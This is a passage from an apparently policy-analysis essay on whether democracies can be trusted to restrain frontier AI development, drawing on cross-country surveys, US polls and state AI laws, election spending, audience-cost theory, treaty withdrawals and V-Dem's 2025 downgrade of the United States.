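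A good test may cost more than it is worth. In the invented example, testing all 179 states produces a net value of 44, or about a quarter of G per state. If a test cost more than that, the coalition should not test everyone, and a free but weak indicator such as regime type might help by showing where to test first. A test is worth about 0.38 of G on average among democracies and 0.12 among autocracies, so if each test cost 0.25 of G, the coalition would do best to test only democracies.

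All these figures treat states as interchangeable, but in frontier AI they are not. Koremenos and colleagues note that many states may be nominally involved in an issue that only a few of them drive. Wrongly admitting the United States would do several orders of magnitude more harm than wrongly admitting Jamaica. With so few countries near the frontier, the average for a whole class of regimes is a poor guide to any one of them, and a partner would learn more from that government's own record.

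The likelihood ratio will also differ from one AI intention to another. It should be highest for repression at home, partly because respect for civil liberties is part of the definition of liberal democracy. The definition doesn't cover the pace of AI development or the testing of models, so for those the ratio could be well above 1.5, close to 1, or even below 1 if voters reward leaders who race to develop AI.

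## Voters and public scrutiny as a brake on AI development

Democracies might restrain AI even when their leaders would rather race, because voters can remove leaders who ignore a danger. For this to happen, the public has to learn of a risk and object to it, voters have to be able to punish the leaders responsible, and those leaders have to respond by regulating. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. The argument concerns two of the five AI intentions, pace and safety precautions, and is more about what a government will do under pressure than what it wants.

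### Public attitudes in 47 countries

If voters in democracies are to act as a brake, it helps if they are warier of AI than people elsewhere, and they do seem to be. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, which Gillespie and colleagues carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. They looked at three attitudes:

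- acceptance, from a single question about how far people accept or approve of the use of AI;
- perceived trustworthiness, from nine items, such as whether AI systems produce accurate output and are safe to use;
- trust, from seven items about people's willingness to rely on an AI system or share information with it.

The table shows how much each attitude, measured on a scale of 1 to 7, changes with one extra point on the Democracy Index. The population controls are age, sex, education and national income per head. The AI literacy controls are people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and whether they have had training. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

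| Controls | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Population | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093* |
| AI literacy | −0.034* | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| Both | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044* |

All the estimates are negative, and the Democracy Index alone accounts for about half of the variation between countries. With every control included, a five-point difference on the index, roughly the gap between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, is associated with a drop of 0.2 to 0.3 points. With those controls, the result for trust is no longer significant, although the paper's abstract describes the association as persisting for all three attitudes.

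The pattern holds when Kiss and Rosa-García leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which had looked like outliers, and when they switch to V-Dem's index of liberal democracy. It also holds with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so it is unlikely to arise only because AI has since damaged democratic institutions. But 47 countries is a small sample for so many controls, and an online panel may represent the population better in some countries than in others.

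Regime type adds much less to a forecast of how wary a country's public is than the first row of the table suggests. Between 61% and 75% of democracy's apparent effect disappears once other facts about the country are known, and a coalition can look up income and education as easily as a democracy score. A coalition that only wanted a forecast could still use the figures without controls, since prediction doesn't depend on why democracy and wariness are correlated.

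The bigger problem is that the survey measures attitudes to using AI rather than developing it. Someone can distrust chatbots and still want their country to build the most powerful models first, and someone who uses AI every day may want strict rules for it. Kiss and Rosa-García also mostly suggest reasons why people in less democratic countries accept AI. They may be used to opaque decisions, more deferential to authority, or inclined to defend the institutions they live under, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. None of this implies that voters in democracies would punish a leader for developing AI too fast.

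The evidence within Europe is mixed. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. In that study, respondents in flawed democracies viewed AI more positively than those in full democracies but were no more likely to trust AI solutions.

### What Americans want from regulation

American polls from the autumn of 2026 address restraint more directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

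Support for regulation is higher still. Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) that 76% of 2,980 Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and even among daily AI users, 73% agreed. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

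These questions are easy to agree with because they leave out the drawbacks of regulation. The answer "too little" covers both people who want labels on AI-generated images and people who want to halt the training of new models. None of the reported figures measures how many Americans would accept slower AI development if China did not slow down. When AP-NORC asked about priorities, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and the same was true of promoting innovation. The parties differed more over competition with other countries. A politician could therefore cite the same polls in support of promises to keep AI under control and to develop it quickly.

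There is good evidence that Americans have learned of the risks and object to them. The third step is more doubtful, because voters need someone better to vote for. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Navigator Research also found that Americans rank AI below inflation and the economy, and a leader can safely defy a large majority on an issue if few people base their vote on it.

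Public opinion may matter to the Chinese government too, but without competitive elections it would have to work through some other route.

### From opinion to law

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California came first, after a false start. Its legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its four main duties, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must:

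- publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models;
- post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents.

The law also protects whistleblowers. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer therefore writes much of the standard that others will hold it to.

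New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company of that size. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

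All three laws address safety precautions and have little direct effect on the pace of AI development. Amodei classes them as transparency laws and wants the government to also have the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. If powerful AI arrives as soon as he expects, it could come before the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

It is also unclear how much voters were responsible for these laws. Newsom signed SB 53 a year before the polls of autumn 2026, and Anthropic says that it helped to pass all three laws. Amodei describes public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should", but public concern and lobbying both supported the laws, so we cannot tell from them what voters would have achieved against a united industry. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that they might have achieved less.

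### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried repeatedly to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress sought support for language that would stop states from enforcing these laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month, Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move since December 2025. It argues that only Congress could override such laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

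Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws but replace them with different federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in the House of Representatives. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators' draft went much further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would override state laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe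 models.

Preemption could therefore weaken or strengthen the brake on AI development. The House draft would mostly replace one set of disclosure rules with another and stop states from adding more. The Senate draft would give up those rules in exchange for a power that no state has claimed, a trade that someone worried about frontier risk might reasonably accept.

Either bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to keep any new law light, because the administration prefers light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that outcome, but his point about the veto doesn't depend on that preference. The checks that make a democracy liberal are meant to stop leaders from abusing power, but they also let one official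 block a safety law that a legislature has passed, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

The dispute also makes American intentions harder to infer. A foreign government would see growing caution in California and New York but resistance to it from the White House, and it would have to sign any agreement with the federal government. State laws may still slow American companies or reveal what they are doing, which is useful to a partner, but they are evidence of constraints on the federal government's plans and only weak evidence of the plans themselves.

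### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules, largely through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

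The money came from two opposed camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore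 defeated a co-author of the law without electing someone who opposed the law's aims, which may make the result less of a warning to other legislators.

In November the industry also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Chow argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

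These results are not clearly a vote on AI. Most Republicans whom either camp supported in close races lost, including some backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards, so a general swing against the president's party explains much of the pattern. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the crypto and AI industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. But most of the money on the losing side was the $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent in Ohio. Some AI money also backed a winner, since a Democrat won Colorado's 8th District with help from Public First.

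The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on AI infrastructure. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Such votes can slow development by making it harder to find sites for computing power, whatever the government intends. Yet a resident can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without having any view on frontier models. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties. Developers can also look for sites elsewhere, including abroad.

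Political spending can still weaken the link between public opinion and law without deciding a close race. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. White has seen cryptocurrency groups do the same, giving small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. The winners backed by AI groups will vote on preemption in the next Congress, when few voters are watching.

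### What outsiders can see

Democracies might check AI development through elections, and also through public scrutiny, because they are easier to observe. Sledge could trace the campaign money because American law requires political committees to disclose it. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a journalist or rival can compare what a company does with what it promised. A whistleblower can reveal what the company left out, and legislators and courts can demand documents it would rather keep private.

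The public gets only part of this information. California's developers publish their frameworks on their websites but send their assessments of catastrophic risk to a state office. What the public learns also depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. According to Amodei, policymakers became more willing to act after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revealed the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The public might have learned of these risks much later if the company had kept the model and its test results to itself.

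Classified military work escapes most of these checks. A government can hide a programme from the press and most legislators, and it can ask courts to protect the secret. An employee who reveals it may go to prison. The Manhattan Project is the best-known precedent. Voters cannot object to a military AI system they have never heard of, so they cannot restrain the intention that rivals may fear most. Amodei warns that AI could give someone enormous power quickly or in secret, bypassing democratic oversight. Yet the coalition he proposes would pool classified computing power for defence, which would move more of its members' AI work out of public view.

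Openness helps observers judge a government more accurately, but it doesn't show that the government intends restraint. Anyone can read the House draft on preemption or look up who funds Leading the Future, and what they learn may well lower their confidence that the United States will be careful.

It can nevertheless change behaviour when other states are ready to punish cheating. Suppose a government would gain g by secretly breaking an AI agreement, its partners would impose a penalty P if they found out, and the chance that they would find out is d. A government that cares only about its own advantage will keep the agreement if

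dP > g.

In an invented example, a government gains 3 from breaching an agreement and faces a penalty of 10 if its partners discover the breach, so it will comply as long as the chance of discovery is above 0.3. It will comply in a commercial laboratory, where journalists and whistleblowers give partners a 0.6 chance of discovering a breach, but cheat in a classified programme, where the chance is only 0.1. Because its intentions are the same in both, a partner should ask how open a particular activity is instead of relying on how open the country is overall.

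### Leaders who need to win

Voters may reward caution, but they also reward success against rivals, and an influential theory implies that this makes democratic leaders try harder to win. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow and colleagues set it out in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999) to explain why democracies rarely fight one another but often fight, and usually defeat, other states.

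Selectorate theory assumes that leaders everywhere want to stay in office. The "selectorate" is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the winning coalition is large, close to half the voters in a simple two-party system. In many autocracies it is a small group of generals, officials or relatives. Leaders can keep their supporters loyal with private rewards, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as security.

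Private rewards become too thin when the leader has to share them among many people. A simplified example shows why this matters in a war. A leader can put an extra 30 units of resources into fighting, which would raise the chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.7, or divide them among the winning coalition. Victory is worth 10 units to each supporter, so the extra effort is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to each. If there are 10 supporters, each would get 3 units from dividing the resources, and the leader does better to pay them. If there are 1,000, each would get only 0.03, and the leader does better to fight harder. In general, with an effort costing E, a rise of q in the chance of victory, a value v of victory to each supporter and W supporters, the leader should make the effort when

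qv > E/W.

The inequality is easier to satisfy as W grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders put more into the wars they fight, because a failed policy is more likely to cost them their office. For the same reason, they choose their wars more carefully and prefer to negotiate when they do not expect to win. Two democracies in a dispute each know that the other would fight hard, so both have reason to settle.

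If voters regard leadership in frontier AI as a kind of victory, the theory predicts that democratic leaders will put more into the race than autocrats would. It also predicts that democratic leaders will be most determined when ahead, since they expect to win, and more interested in an agreement when behind. Members of a coalition of democracies could then be at peace with one another and still race hard against China. The likelihood ratio for inferring the pace of development from regime type would fall below 1.

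Safety is a public good too, and a leader with a large winning coalition should want to prevent an AI disaster that would harm millions of voters. The theory alone does not predict which good such a leader would put first, which depends largely on what voters can see before the next election. They would notice if a rival overtook their country, but they might never know that a safety test had prevented an accident, so leaders may get more credit for speed. The American polls point the other way, with 64% calling the current pace too fast, though nobody knows whether they would still think so if they learned that China had taken the lead.

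AI competition also differs from the wars that the theory explains. Private investors pay for much of frontier development, so a president does not have to choose between funding it and rewarding supporters, and the size of the winning coalition may matter less. The coalition could also shrink if drones replaced soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders, as Amodei fears, because a leader with a drone army would need fewer supporters to stay in power. That leader would have less reason to provide public goods, including safety, even if the country had been a democracy when it built the drones.

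## Whether democracies keep their commitments over time

Even voters who would do nothing to slow AI development might punish a leader for breaking a promise about it. If so, other governments can learn more from an elected leader's promise than from one made by a ruler who is accountable to nobody. Of the five AI intentions, this bears on keeping agreements. The argument holds only if voters do punish leaders who break promises, and if a promise outlasts the leader who made it.

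### Audience costs

The concept of "audience costs" comes from the study of military crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a test of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can fight, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, meaning political damage at home, which are greater the longer the dispute has been public.

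Suppose a government threatens to fight for a territory worth 6 units to it. War would cost a determined government 4 units, leaving it 2 better off, and a reluctant one 9, leaving it 3 worse off. The rival cannot tell them apart and resists 80% of threats. If backing down is free, the reluctant government should bluff, because it gets the territory a fifth of the time and otherwise loses nothing, an average gain of 1.2. If backing down costs 2 units at home, the same bluff yields 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the reluctant government keeps quiet. The determined one would fight if resisted, expects 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and still makes the threat. In general, bluffing pays when

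(1 − r)v > ra,

where r is the chance of resistance, v the value of the prize and a the audience cost. Once the rival realises that threats are mostly genuine, it will resist fewer of them, and some bluffing becomes worthwhile again. Audience costs therefore make threats more believable without making them certain. They can also trap a leader. If backing down cost more than 3 units, even the reluctant government would fight once it had made the threat.

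Fearon expected democracies to make more credible threats because elected leaders cannot control whether voters punish them for backing down. The same reasoning can apply to a promise of restraint. A government that has publicly promised to withhold any AI model that fails a joint safety test will keep its word if the political damage at home from breaking it would outweigh the model's value. But a promise about AI might have to hold for years, while a rival may test a threat within days.

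### Trade agreements

The best evidence on promises concerns trade. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) argues that how credibly leaders can commit to a future course of action depends on their political system. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff 2002) works out one way this difference could arise.

In their model, all leaders want higher tariffs than the typical voter does, because protected industries reward them. Voters see prices rise but cannot tell whether tariffs or a bad world economy caused it, so they sometimes remove a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement helps such a leader because it commits the government to lower tariffs, and voters will hear its partners complain if it cheats. The leader gives up some tariffs for a better chance of re-election, and this bargain is worth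 more the more elections matter.

Mansfield and colleagues then analysed 223,568 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year between 1951 and 1992. After controls for economic size, distance, alliances and other influences, the predicted chance of forming a trade agreement in a given year was 0.57% for two democracies, 0.28% for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13% for two autocracies. Two democracies were about four times as likely as two autocracies to reach an agreement, or three times as likely on a different measure of democracy. This large difference is in how often countries signed agreements, not in whether they kept them.

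The argument also assumes that voters want more restraint than their leaders do, and Mansfield and colleagues set aside the opposite case. The assumption may hold for AI, since most Americans want more regulation than they have. A president could use an AI agreement with inspections to prove to them that the government was being careful. If the public wanted speed instead, the model would give no reason to expect democracies to sign. Dai's *Political Regimes and International Trade* (2002) made a similar objection to earlier work by the same three authors. She found that whether two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would depends on what their decision-makers want, so we cannot predict more cooperation from institutions alone.

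The evidence on trade agreements is less favorable to democracies. Harvard International Review's *Cashing in on Cooperation* reports that democracies are more likely than other states to face complaints at the World Trade Organization that their policies break its rules. The United States and Europe have missed deadlines for correcting violations, largely in cases that required new legislation. Democracies may attract more complaints because their markets are valuable enough to justify a legal dispute and their laws are easy to read, so the complaints don't show that they break the rules more often. The missed deadlines do show that a legislature can obstruct a government's commitments as well as help secure them.

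### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Autocrats may also face a domestic audience that can punish them for backing down. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, points out that most authoritarian leaders depend on party officials, military officers or relatives, who can remove them. These elites make a leader's word credible only if they can coordinate against the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Saddam Hussein controlled Iraq's intelligence services and filled top offices with relatives and loyalists, so his subordinates had little chance of removing him and much to lose if he fell.

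Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action, assuming that targets resist less when they believe the challenger. Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a whole, but most of the advantage disappeared when she separated the autocracies by type.

| Government making the challenge | Predicted chance that the target resists |
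|---|---|
| Established democracy | 0.27 |
| Single-party regime | 0.27 |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family can replace the monarch | 0.27 |
| Military regime | 0.37 |
| Democracy less than three years old | 0.44 |
| Personalist regime (one leader, free of checks by other elites) | 0.48 |

The estimate for military regimes is too imprecise to distinguish them from democracies. The estimate for new democracies is also uncertain, but it fits Weeks's argument that foreigners cannot yet tell whether a young democracy actually follows its formal rules. A coalition that relied on these results would exclude personalist rulers and be wary of very new democracies, but it would have no reason to doubt a stable single-party state more than an established democracy. China was a single-party state in this period, but it is less clear whether its elites could remove Xi Jinping today.

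Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. They studied the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any leaders whose choices depended on how the public at home would react if they backed down. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not interpret democratic threats as the theory predicts. No public that opposed force in these crises punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

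A defender of the theory can reply that leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down avoid bluffing, so the punishment is rarely seen. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think the main reason is that bluffs are bad policy. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a 2018 article, still treats whether audience costs exist and how to measure them as unresolved.

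In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found another weakness in the evidence for a democratic advantage. The datasets researchers had most often used to show it contain few successful democratic threats, and few real threats of any kind. Many of the disputes in them involve shows or uses of force with no demand attached. When Downes and Sechser used a new dataset limited to explicit coercive demands, threats by democracies were no more successful than those by other states. This also weakens Weeks's results, which rest on one of the older datasets.

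Established democracies seem more willing to sign agreements, at least on trade, and they may be more credible than personalist rulers. The studies do not show that democracies are more credible than stable, non-personalist autocracies. None measures whether governments keep promises to give up a military or technical advantage, which an AI agreement would require.

Snyder and Borghard's findings also suggest how a promise about AI might fail to constrain a government. If a government promises "appropriate" testing, voters will struggle to tell whether it has broken the promise. They can more easily tell whether it has broken a promise to delay a particular kind of model, but it will probably lose votes only if the public wanted the delay. In that case voters are enforcing their own views on AI, and the promise itself adds little.

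### When the next leader disagrees

Audience costs apply to a leader's own promises. A successor who campaigned against a promise may pay a price for keeping it.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Keeping the order would have meant breaking a promise to his voters, so democratic accountability worked against the safety rule.

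A foreign government might discount this case because any president can cancel an executive order. Commitments with deeper roots in domestic politics could last longer. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, a 1993 article on Japan and the United States, argues that domestic constraints may keep leaders faithful to a multilateral regime even when international circumstances do not compel them. But American presidents have also left three major nuclear agreements:

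- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Trump withdrew in 2019.
- The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump abandoned it in 2018.

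The Senate had approved the first two by large majorities, but neither president asked Congress before withdrawing. Barack Obama never submitted the third to the Senate as a treaty.

Some of these exits damage America's reputation more than others. Both treaties allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of secretly violating it for years, so a partner could see that exit as enforcement. The Iranian case is worse because the United States reimposed the sanctions it had lifted after international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. It is also the closest precedent for an AI agreement in which a state accepts limits and inspections in return for chips. Such a state would have to consider that a new president could take away the chips after the state had given up its own programme.

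How long a promise lasts depends partly on whether the opposition supports it. If each American presidential election had a 30% chance of producing a president who would drop an agreement, the agreement would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of surviving three elections. If the risk were 5%, the chance would be 86%. An autocracy with a 3% risk of reversal each year would have a 69% chance of keeping the agreement over the same twelve years. These rates are invented, but they show why a partner should look at what the opposition says as well as what the government promises. On Amodei's timetable for powerful AI, an agreement might need to survive only one election before its most important test, though rules on using the technology would have to last much longer.

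Autocracies also reverse their commitments, and they can do so without an election. In January 2021 Vladimir Putin approved a five-year extension of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but he suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Later that year Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. It had already annexed Crimea in 2014, despite promising twenty years earlier to respect Ukraine's borders. China's record is disputed. Britain holds that Beijing broke the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong by imposing a national security law there in 2020.

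The American and Russian records differ most clearly in how the two countries reneged. The American exits were public, and two came with notice. Russia also made some public exits, but by Washington's account it built a banned missile while claiming to observe the INF Treaty. A hidden breach gives the violator a head start because its partner doesn't know to respond. In frontier AI, though, even six months' notice of an exit could be too short for the partner to catch up.

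Two countries are too few to rank whole classes of regimes. If Russia counts as personalist, its record fits Weeks's distinction between kinds of autocracy at least as well as it fits a distinction between autocracies and democracies.

### The American downgrade

A coalition that chose its members by regime type would also have to deal with members whose regimes change. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and respect for civil liberties. The United States' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and recovered to 0.79 by 2023, then fell to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 drop the largest one-year fall in American history. It moved the country from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries and from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy.

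| V-Dem index for the United States | Earlier score | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |

The main reason is that Congress stopped checking the president. Nord and colleagues write that Congress let the administration cancel or redirect money assigned by law and had become unlikely to investigate even illegal conduct. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and sued newspapers over their reporting. The index for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal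 Democracy* (2026) quotes V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, as saying that a comparable suppression of democratic institutions took Viktor Orbán about four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about ten in India.

The quality of American elections did not contribute to the fall, because V-Dem reassesses it only in election years and had judged the 2024 elections free and fair. Its next report will also cover the November 2026 midterms. If the new Congress investigates the president more than the last one did, the score could regain some of the lost points.

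The decline affects the parts of democracy that audience costs depend on. Voters learn about a broken promise largely from the press and legislative inquiries. Weeks cites an argument by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev that democracies have higher audience costs only where press freedom is strongly protected. A country could therefore keep free elections while its promises became less informative.

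Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, added a commentary to the same report. They stand by the data but call the boundaries between classes arbitrary and some of the conclusions about global decline overstated. They do not dispute the American fall, which they call "the big story". That year, 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy scores. The American label is less certain than the fall, because V-Dem marks the United States as close enough to the boundary that it could still belong in the higher class. The scores also rest on expert judgement, so a sceptic may suspect that they partly reflect the experts' politics.

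Other organisations use different thresholds. The Economist Intelligence Unit has called the United States a "flawed democracy" since 2016 and gave it 7.85 out of 10 for 2024. Freedom House, an American research group, gave it 84 out of 100 for the same year and classed it as "free". Neither score covers 2025, so they cannot confirm or refute V-Dem's result. For 2025, Nord and colleagues cite harsher assessments, including one from the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who says the country now has some type of authoritarian regime, but they chose these assessments to support their own. Depending on the source, a coalition limited to the top class of democracies would have excluded the United States from 2016, from 2025, or not at all so far.

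### When a member no longer qualifies

A membership rule that admits any democracy still admits the United States, but a coalition founded in 2024 for liberal democracies would by now have to expel it, change the rule or ignore the rule. If the coalition expelled the United States, it would lose the leading AI companies and much of its computing power, so it would almost certainly change or ignore the rule instead. Either choice would exempt the most powerful member from a test that everyone else had to pass, and weaker members could expect the same exemption.

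Countries change regime class often enough for a coalition to plan for it. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, a net loss of about 2.3% a year. If each of twelve liberal democracies independently had a 2.3% chance of losing that status each year, the chance that all twelve would keep it for ten years would be about 6%. Rich, long-established democracies are probably safer, though the United States was both and still lost that status. Declines can also go much further. According to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*, 28 of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 have become autocracies.

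A review clause would need a trigger that data revisions can't set off. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years in every edition, so a state near a boundary between classes could lose its class because of revised data. A large fall in a state's score would be a safer trigger than crossing a boundary. V-Dem requires a cumulative fall of 0.1 on its Electoral Democracy Index before it records an episode of decline, and the United States fell by about that much in 2025 alone.

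The members would then have to be willing to act. In the European Union, all the other governments must agree that a member is seriously and persistently breaching the Union's values before they can suspend its voting rights. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but each offered to veto action against the other. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. An AI coalition could let a large majority suspend a member, but its strongest founder would have to accept that the rule might one day be used against it.

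Members also need something to withhold. In a project led by the United States, such as Belfield's, Washington could cut off its partners much more easily than they could cut it off. The partners' leverage would come from things the United States cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Since nobody can take back a model's trained parameters once they are shared, a coalition that expects its membership to change should keep the parameters to itself and offer only online access, which it can switch off.

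Suspending a member whose democracy has declined would usually make more sense than expelling it. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the democratic declines in the current worldwide wave, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. A suspended member could lose access to new models but still have to admit inspectors, because its partners would have a greater need to see inside its laboratories.

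Even a well-designed clause of this kind would not have been triggered by the change in American policy that mattered most for AI safety. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, V-Dem still classified the United States as a liberal democracy, and it did not publish the downgrade until fourteen months later. A clause triggered by conduct, such as a government's decision to stop collecting safety test results, would have applied the same day.

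## How rivalry leads democracies to race

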